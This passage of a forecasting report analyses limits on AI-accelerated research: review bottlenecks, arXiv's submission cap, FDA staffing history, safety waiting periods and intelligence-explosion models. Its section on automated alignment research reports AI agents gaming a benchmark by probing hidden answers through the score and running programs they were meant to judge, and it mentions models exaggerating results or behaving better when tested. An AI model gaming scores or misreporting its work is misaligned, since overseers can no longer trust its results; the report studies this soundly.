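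An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before anyone can merge them. Anthropic tested it on old code and estimated that it could have stopped about a third of the bugs that had led to incidents on its chatbot's website. Very good engineers had missed all of those bugs, so AI review clearly adds something to human review. But the test does not show that it could replace human reviewers. Both would have missed about two thirds of the bugs in the test, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the AI raised or how many bugs it would have missed that people caught.

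Independent data show similar pressure on reviewers elsewhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI came to write about 90 per cent of its pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone normally reviews before they are merged into the shared code. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging. They drew more comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time went on reading and discussion, not rewriting.

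A 20 per cent delay is small for a doubled workload. In the queue above, going from 4 arrivals a day to 8 would triple the time in the system, and going from 5 to 10 would create a backlog that grows without limit. The company's delay was smaller partly because its automated review replaced some human review instead of only adding to it.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) gives much larger figures, from data on 22,000 developers. Faros sells software for tracking developers' work, so it has an interest in finding problems. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Its *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports the delays separately. In the periods of highest use, the median wait for a first review was 2.6 times as long, and the median time in review was 5.4 times as long. Code changes were also about 50 per cent larger,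 so reviewers had more to read each time.

Not all the evidence agrees. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five AI agents studied merged faster, on average, than those from people, although those from four of the agents received more comments. Average merging time leaves out changes that reviewers rejected or never reached, so it can stay low while a backlog grows. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers, and 78 per cent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. About a quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

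### A cap on papers

arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to turn away poor ones. Its monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two years to reach 40,363. Gault (2026), of the news site 404 Media, quotes the chair of arXiv's advisory council as saying that a small group of authors takes up much of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait for days or weeks.

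Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes this limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. arXiv had already added several other restrictions in the previous year, including a rule that new authors need an existing author to endorse them.

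October's submissions still reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent, and it might have risen more without the cap. But the cap limits only the most prolific submitters. If more people each send one or two papers, the moderators will be just as busy. The cap also applies regardless of quality, so an author with three good papers has to hold one back while another author's two poor papers go ahead.

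By June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests (proposed code changes) a month on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The web browser project Ladybird now accepts changes only from its own maintainers. This spares them from reviewing strangers' submissions, but it also shuts out useful work.

### Hiring more drug reviewers

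The obvious alternative to rationing is to hire more reviewers, as the US government did on a large scale after Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Drug companies began paying fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, and the FDA agreed to deadlines for its decisions. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the drug review staff grew from about 1,300 to 2,300. Between 1993 and 2001, the median approval time for standard drugs, those that offered no major advance on existing treatments, fell from 27 months to 14.

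The Act caused only part of the fall in approval times, which were already falling before it passed. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, estimated that without the Act they would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. They actually fell to 14.2. The Act therefore made approval about 1.4 times as fast as it would have been, with 77 per cent more staff. One reason the gain was not larger is that approval time includes the months companies spend fixing problems the FDA has found, which extra reviewers cannot shorten.

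Most of the improvement came in the first five years. After 1998 the approval time for standard drugs with entirely new ingredients rose again, from about 13 months to 20. Congress had shortened the deadlines in 1997 and given reviewers new duties, such as meeting companies on request during a drug's development. GAO found that these changes increased reviewers' workload and may have reduced their training and led more of them to leave.

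Whether faster review harmed patients is disputed. According to GAO, 3.10 per cent of the drugs the FDA approved in the eight years before the Act were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47 per cent for the eight years after it. The FDA replied that this was not a real increase, which is reasonable with so few withdrawals. GAO also found that the rate rose from 1.56 per cent for drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.34 per cent for 1997–2000, but both periods came after the Act.

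*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) also counted drugs that later received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. With up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the Act had received a warning or been withdrawn, compared with 21.2 before it. The study could not establish that the Act caused the increase, since companies may, for example, have been developing riskier kinds of drugs.

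The most worrying evidence is a finding by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have severe safety problems later. After the FDA pointed out errors in the data, Carpenter revised the figures to 15 per cent of 88 such drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) suggested that the rush cuts short the final discussions, when officials decide what warnings a drug needs. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, a team that included an FDA economist, replied that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations.

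This record is good evidence that more reviewers can shorten a queue, and weaker evidence that firm deadlines make decisions worse. At present, faster review would speed up the development of a single drug only slightly. In the earlier drug timeline, the regulator's decision took 1.3 of the 15.5 years, so an instant decision would make the whole process only 1.09 times as fast. If AI and overlapping trials cut the total to 5.3 years and the decision still took 1.3, review would take up about a quarter of the time.

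### Ways to relieve the limit

AI reviewers can help a lot if they take over even part of the load. In the queue example, 12 arrivals a day produce a backlog that keeps growing. If AI could safely handle a third of them, the remaining 8 would each take half a day on average. Developers have not yet seen such a clear benefit. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code. Its interviews suggested that a growing load leads people to adopt AI review, which could hide a real benefit.

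A company that replaces human review with AI review loses an independent check. If a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each miss 20 per cent of bugs, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may misunderstand the problem in the same way and miss nearly all of the mistakes.

Checking a sample saves much more time. A person who examines 300 randomly chosen results and finds no errors can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of all the results are wrong. That may be enough for dataset labels, but sampling is little use against a rare disaster. Somebody who checks a random tenth of the work has a 90 per cent chance of missing the one change that would destroy a database.

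In mathematics, an AI system can write a proof in a formal language, and a small, well-tested program can then check that every step follows from the ones before, so no person has to read the proof, however long it is. OpenAI withdrew three and repaired 14 of its 372 October results within days, and a proof checker would have rejected any whose arguments had a gap. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In the proof language Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers (whole numbers from 0 up), so a careless statement can be true only because of that rule. Reading one statement is far quicker than reading a 100-page proof, but a mathematician who skips the proof may not learn the idea behind it. The same method can show that a program meets its specification, but it can't settle empirical questions such as whether a drug works.

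Dropping review altogether removes the delay but leaves users to find the mistakes, which can be sensible when mistakes are quick to fix. Suppose one change in 100 causes a fault, and a half-hour review would catch half of these faults. If each fault takes 20 hours to fix, a review saves an average of 6 minutes of repair work but takes 30 minutes. If each fault takes 200 hours to fix, a review saves an average of an hour, twice the time it takes.

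Some companies seem to be making this choice without much thought. Faros found that 31 per cent more changes were merged without review, and that incidents per pull request more than tripled. If the total number of changes grew by more than 31 per cent, the share merged without review fell, so the rise in incidents may have other causes, such as larger changes or tired reviewers.

### Whether people will always need to check

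On one view, human review is a temporary habit that organisations designed for the speed at which people write, and they will redesign it. Supporters of this view can point out that people are poor reviewers. Anthropic's automated reviewer found bugs that excellent engineers had missed, and many of the company's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own. Programmers stopped reading the output of compilers, which translate their code into machine instructions, once compilers had proved reliable. Avasthi (2026) similarly complains that arXiv's cap ties the amount of research entering the record to the moderators' spare time instead of to the amount of research people do.

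The opposing view is that results are useful only because somebody has checked them, and that checking matters more as research speeds up. If a finding depends on 50 earlier ones and each is 98 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all 50 are right is only 36 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it is 95 per cent. An AI system can also exaggerate its results, as both models did in Epoch AI's test of unaided research, whereas a compiler follows fixed rules. Reviewing is also how people keep track of what their organisation is doing. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

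The argument about accumulated errors is strong, but it supports checking in general, not necessarily checking by people. Once an AI reviewer has a long record of catching mistakes that independent tests later confirm, a human reader adds little to the accuracy of routine code. AI companies also have a strong incentive to stop waiting for human review, so it will probably limit their coding for months or a few years rather than decades. People will keep deciding which results to trust for longer where tests take years, as in medicine, or where the AI would be reviewing itself.

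## Estimating the time taken by safety work

AI companies also spend time making sure a new system is safe to train, use or release. This safety work includes testing, alignment research (on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), protecting models from theft, and sometimes waiting. A month of testing may delay all of a company's work or only the launch, so a forecaster cannot estimate the total delay by adding up the days spent on safety.

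annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, distinguishes waits that block public release, use inside the company, and the training of later versions. The table adds research that has to succeed before a company goes any further.

| Safety work | What has to wait | What can continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before public release | Sales to customers | All research inside the company | Government access before release |
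| Checks before researchers use a new model | Research with that model | Research with older models | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Delays to training | The next model | Experiments and work on existing models | Anthropic's six-week delay |
| Safety research that must succeed | The next step, however long the research takes | Whatever the rule allows | Limits proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist |

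Checks before release need not slow research. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of its most advanced new models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. During such a pause, the company's own researchers can still use the models, although lost sales would eventually leave less money for chips.

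The US government's framework also concerns release. An executive order of June 2026 called for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The framework is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but officials can apply pressure in other ways. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

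Suppose a company finishes a model every 180 days and gives the government 30 days to examine each one before release. Customers get each model 30 days later, but new models still arrive every 180 days. If research speeds up tenfold, customers can get a new model every 18 days, provided that officials can examine two at once. The examination still delays each model by 30 days, but it limits the pace of releases only when officials have more models than they can handle.

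### A fixed wait in a faster cycle

A wait that stops research has a much larger effect. Suppose a company does 180 days of research to produce a new model, then stops for 14 days to test it. The cycle takes 194 days, and the wait is 7 per cent of it. If research goes 10 times faster, it takes 18 days and the whole cycle takes 32, which is about 6 times as fast. The wait is then 44 per cent of the cycle. Even with infinitely fast research, each cycle would take 14 days, so cycles could never be more than about 14 times as fast.

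Longer waits lower this ceiling sharply. The next table shows how many times faster the cycle becomes with waits of different lengths.

| Speed-up of the research itself | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 14 | 4 | 3 |

These figures overstate the delay if other research continues during the wait. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so the company loses only the extra help that the new one would have given. Suppose the new model makes research 20 per cent faster than its predecessor. Researchers using the old model would then take 14 days to do what would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait sets research back by 2.3 days. The accelerated cycle takes 20.3 days instead of 32, which makes it about 9 times as fast as the original cycle instead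 of 6 times.

Waiting sets research back further when each model is a bigger improvement on the last. If the new model doubled the pace of research, the 14-day wait would set research back by 7 days. These delays also add up, because a late model delays its successors.

Part of the wait can overlap with training. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would save copies of a model throughout its training and send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each. Staff could use a copy only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and 90 later. Training would continue in the meantime, so when it finished, researchers might already be free to use a copy from a few weeks earlier. annawang decided against pausing training during the wait, partly because companies would then submit fewer copies for testing. They would also accumulate better methods during the pause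 and make a bigger jump when training resumed.

### What Anthropic's delays cost

Amodei announced two delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the longer one, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted to improve its protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

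A reader of the post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out.

The shorter delay is an experiment in which Anthropic pledges to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic may still use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait from every leading company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add 84 days, even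 if all research stopped during each one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the six-week delay to matter even less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the group's model, which probably underestimates the effect slightly.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models during the delay, and the January training run can use whatever they discover. If algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, which is Ho's best guess, a run that starts six weeks later needs about 23 per cent less computing power to reach the same result.

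The company loses six weeks of help from the new model, but this can set its research back by only a few days. If the new model would make research 6 per cent faster (an invented figure), 42 days of work without it would take 42/1.06, or 39.6, days with it, so the company loses 2.4 days. If the model would make research 20 per cent faster, the company loses 7 days. The AI Futures Project's estimate would be much too low if the dangerous capabilities depended on a larger pretrained model and other research could not replace it, because delaying the run that trains that model by six weeks would then delay the capabilities by about six weeks.

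A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a period would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The table combines its results with Lifland's.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
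|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are the middle of wide ranges. The figures for the longer waits assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to an AI model. The two sets of estimates fit together well, but this only weakly confirms them because they rely on the same model. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the waits would not provide that much extra time.

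Limiting the resources for research could delay progress for longer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay a rapid take-off by about a year. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for this research, so the cap would cut the research share by more than three quarters. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that much experiment compute would roughly halve the pace of algorithmic progress, even if the company kept all of its AI labour. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining a cap with a waiting period if politically feasible, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more effect in the long run.

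However, more safety research does not necessarily slow capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. New capabilities arrive later if the extra power for safety comes from capabilities research, but on the same dates as before if it comes from customers. In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is lower to begin with. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet, but the example shows why a forecaster should ask where a company gets the computing power for its safety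 work.

### Whether AI speeds up safety research too

The length of a delay is much harder to predict when a company has to wait for safety research to succeed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a rule that would require this. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

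Under such a rule, the pace depends on how much AI speeds up safety research. Suppose each step forward needs 180 days of capabilities research and 180 days of safety research, done in parallel. If AI makes the capabilities research 10 times faster and the safety research 3 times faster, they take 18 and 60 days. A company that waits for both then moves 3 times as fast as before, while one that doesn't wait for the safety research moves 10 times as fast and completes more than three capabilities steps for every safety step.

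Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) provides the most striking evidence that AI can speed up safety research. The experiment tested ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. Two researchers spent a week adjusting four existing methods and scored 23 per cent. AI agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, took five more days and scored 97 per cent, at a cost of about $22 for each hour that one copy worked.

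The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They started with the researchers' code and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues accept in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this repeated scoring let the agents tune their methods to the test. The agents also found ways to cheat. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On a coding task, the strong model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but agents ran the programs instead. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but had not predicted any of these tricks.

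The methods transferred unevenly to other problems. The best one scored 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, still double the human result. Another leading method scored 75 per cent on mathematics but made coding results worse. Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Wen and colleagues say this method had scored 78 per cent in the original experiment, and suspect that they applied it badly. One failed attempt cannot show whether the 97 per cent method would have worked, but it does show that a high score on small models does not guarantee that a method will work at full scale.

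The agents' success also depended on people giving each one a different starting point. Without this help, the nine copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. This supports the earlier concern that copies of one model add less variety than the same number of people.

AI has also helped with the more practical task of finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding them at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them. The goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system and met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early.

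In both cases the AI systems had a clear measure of success. A jailbreak either works or it doesn't, and Anthropic deliberately chose a research problem that a computer could score. The company warns that most alignment problems are not this easy to score, and that they are often vaguer than problems in capabilities research.

This difference makes sense because a capabilities researcher can test whether a model solves more problems than the last one did, while a safety researcher often wants to show that a model will not do something disastrous, even in situations nobody has tried. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a company needs about 3 million tests without a failure. AI could run these tests quickly, but they would prove little if they were unlike real use, or if the model behaved better whenever it recognised a test.

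Checking can be quick. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect checking to become harder if AI systems produce ideas that people cannot follow, and they think the main bottleneck in alignment research is already moving from having ideas to designing good tests. If judging results takes a third of safety researchers' time and AI speeds up only the rest, safety research can become at most three times as fast. Nobody has measured that share, so the threefold limit is only a plausible guess.

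### Competition and the promise to pause

Safety work can limit the pace of research only if companies are willing to wait for it. Anthropic's decision to drop a commitment in February 2026 is the clearest evidence that competition makes them less willing to wait.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts that Anthropic promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training temporarily if its models became more powerful faster than it could put the necessary safety procedures in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require.

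Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, no longer contained the promise. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. It also thought one company might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the company would now pause only if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the danger was material. Publicly stated safety goals replaced the firm commitments tied to capability levels.

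When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its twofold threshold, its policy no longer included an automatic pause. Amodei describes the delays that followed as voluntary. A forecaster should therefore not add a fixed delay for crossing the threshold.

Anthropic's argument makes sense for a company whose rivals would continue if it paused. But any other company could use the same argument, and if they all did, nobody would pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted safety commitments from any AI company. One company's decision doesn't prove how the others will behave, but this one is strong evidence because Anthropic had made safety central to its reputation and gave competition as a reason for the change.

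The November delay is evidence on the other side. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interpreted the company's share-sale documents as meaning that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic delayed its training run without waiting for its rivals. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

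How large a sacrifice the delay was depends on how one measures it. If Anthropic's nearest rival was three months behind, six weeks would be nearly half of Anthropic's lead. But if the delay postpones new capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, it uses up about 3 per cent of that lead, and the company still gets six weeks to protect its weights before the next model exists. Measures that postpone capabilities this little are the most likely to survive competition, but they also slow research the least.

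Companies are more likely to adopt expensive measures if their rivals have to do the same. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

A US law could remove much of the competitive pressure between American companies, but opponents could argue that it would let China catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) answers that the real US advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. If that is right, the US could require waits of 60 to 90 days without losing that advantage. Lifland doubts that such short delays would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small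 would take many years of slower progress, which is far longer than the US lead and so would probably require an agreement with China.

Present evidence suggests that voluntary measures alone would add days or weeks to a timeline for AI research, a law like the one Amodei proposes would add months, and a strict cap on research compute would add about a year. Safety work would become the main limit only if companies had to wait for difficult safety research to succeed, and no company has yet bound itself to do that.

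## Combining the estimates into a forecast

A forecaster who has estimated each limit separately can combine them in six steps:

1. Fix the outcome, including the field, the baseline and the period.
2. Estimate the labour multiplier.
3. Choose exponents or an elasticity to convert labour into results.
4. Add fixed delays, such as waiting periods for safety tests.
5. Allow for diminishing returns.
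6. State a range, and the assumptions behind each end of it.

### A worked forecast for AI research

Suppose we want to forecast how much faster one AI company's models will improve over the next year than they did before AI helped much with the research. The labour multiplier is 10, roughly what Cotra inferred for Anthropic. Training compute grows as usual, and the company's experiment compute does not exceed its earlier trend.

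Greenblatt's formula, with his preferred exponent of 0.55, implies that algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). Algorithms account for two thirds of progress, so overall progress is 2.7 times as fast (2/3 × 3.5 + 1/3). The table also includes the two other exponents he finds somewhat plausible.

| Labour's exponent | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
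| 0.55 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

In the Redwood Research post that gives this formula, Greenblatt trusts it only for increases below about 30-fold. Even at 30-fold, the three exponents give answers from 2.2 to 7.5.

At 2.7 times the normal pace, 180 days' worth of progress takes 67 days. A new fixed wait of 14 days that stopped all research would lengthen this to 81 days and cut the speed-up to 2.2. If research continued with the previous model during the wait, progress might be delayed by only 2.3 days, as in the earlier example, and the speed-up would be 2.6.

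### Why a single rise in labour fades

The fifth step needs an equation for progress over time. Economists often use this one, which adds an allowance for duplicated work to the earlier equation for diminishing returns:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is research effort (labour and experiment compute combined), and c is a constant. λ (lambda) is below 1 when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

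Normally, the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so progress stays steady. Suppose both grow at the made-up rate of 50 per cent a year used earlier. AI then multiplies the top by 3.5 once, after which the top keeps growing at its usual rate. Algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast at first, but this also makes the bottom, A^β, grow faster, so the speed-up shrinks.

| Period | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Overall speed-up |
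|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Average over year 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average over year 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Average over year 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The company's algorithms end up about three years ahead of where they would have been, and then improve at the old pace. A single rise in labour therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, although the three-year gain remains.

For the first year, exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 give average speed-ups of 1.5 and 2.4. Varying the labour multiplier as well, from Kwa's 2.5 to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, widens the range to 1.2 to 2.5. A forecaster could therefore report a speed-up of about 2 for the year, with this range from the two assumptions. The true figure could easily be higher, because the calculation assumes that AI gets no better at research during the year and that the company moves no extra chips to experiments.

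### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the effect on the starting speed-up of 2.7.

| Assumption | Lower value | Speed-up | Higher value | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's exponent | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Labour multiplier | 2.5 | 1.4 | 12 | 2.9 |
| ρ, with labour's weight at 0.55 | −1 | 1.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Experiment compute | On trend | 2.7 | Twice the trend | 3.6 |
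| Algorithms' share of progress | One half | 2.3 | Three quarters | 2.9 |

The forecast depends most on the exponent on labour, which nobody has measured well. METR's study of Anthropic does not settle its value. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. A labour multiplier of 10 with an exponent of 0.3 produces that figure, but so does a multiplier of 3.7 with an exponent of 0.55. Diminishing returns could also explain why a multiplier of 10 now produces less than it would have at first.

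In a drug programme, the exponent hardly matters because the trials take most of the time. In the earlier timeline, discovery and animal tests took 5 of the 15.5 years. If all of that were thinking and AI made it ten times as fast, the programme would take 11 years, a speed-up of 1.4. Infinitely fast thinking would raise the speed-up only to 1.5. Combining the tenfold faster thinking with a cut in the trials from 9.2 years to 3 would raise it to 3.2, so a forecaster should put most effort into estimating how far developers can shorten trials.

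### When AI research would keep accelerating

The gain from a single rise in labour fades, but AI labour may keep rising as algorithms improve. If AI does all the thinking and an improvement doubles its efficiency, the same chips can do twice as much research. Progress then speeds up only if the extra research produces the next doubling sooner than the last one.

If labour has an exponent of a within research effort, and both chips and people stay fixed, the equation becomes:

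growth rate of A = constant × A^(λa − β)

Progress accelerates if λa is greater than β. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λa/β, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort improves software more than enough to produce the next doubling of effort. The result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips.

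*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) applies this to the scenario in which AI multiplies cognitive labour by 900. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months and that automation initially makes this about 8 times as fast (range 2 to 32), so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The table shows what happens after that, using their middle values for λ (0.6) and a (0.5).

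| r | First doubling | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 days | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 8 days |
| 3.6 | 11 days | 2.5 days |

These figures assume a constant r, whereas Davidson and Houlden's full model lowers r as software approaches its physical limits. They estimate that those limits are 6 to 16 years' worth of progress away. They ran the full model many times with different inputs, and about 60 per cent of runs compressed more than three years of AI progress into one year, while about 20 per cent compressed more than ten. The model assumes that nobody pauses to understand or check the AI systems' work, so human review and safety work would lower these percentages.

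Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, points out that even when r is below 1, the feedback multiplies progress by 1/(1 − r) if computing power keeps growing. If r is 0.5 and new chips double the number of AI researchers, their work improves software by half a doubling. That supplies another half-doubling of researchers, who improve software by a quarter-doubling, and so on. Software improves by one full doubling in total, twice as much as without the feedback. Davidson's quick estimate for this case, including faster growth in the number of researchers, is that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast and overall progress about 2.1 times as fast.

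### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which implies an r above 1. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares this result with several others, including those of Erdil and colleagues on computer chess and Ho and Whitfill on language models and computer vision.

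| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
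| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The ranges also understate the uncertainty, because converting a measurement into r takes a lot of judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, based on how quickly computer-vision systems came to need less compute to train as the number of researchers grew. They double this to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be inventing methods for ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030. Without the doubling, their method would give about 0.6, which is below 1.

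### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI

Using a single r means treating many weak AI researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli illustrates the problem by considering Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only total labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same computing power is spread across all of them. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve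 fast enough, so each has its own version of r, and both values must be above 1.

The efficiency calculation compares two growth rates. Each year, AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient, and the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Measured in doublings, efficiency has grown 1.07 times as fast as the number of researchers.

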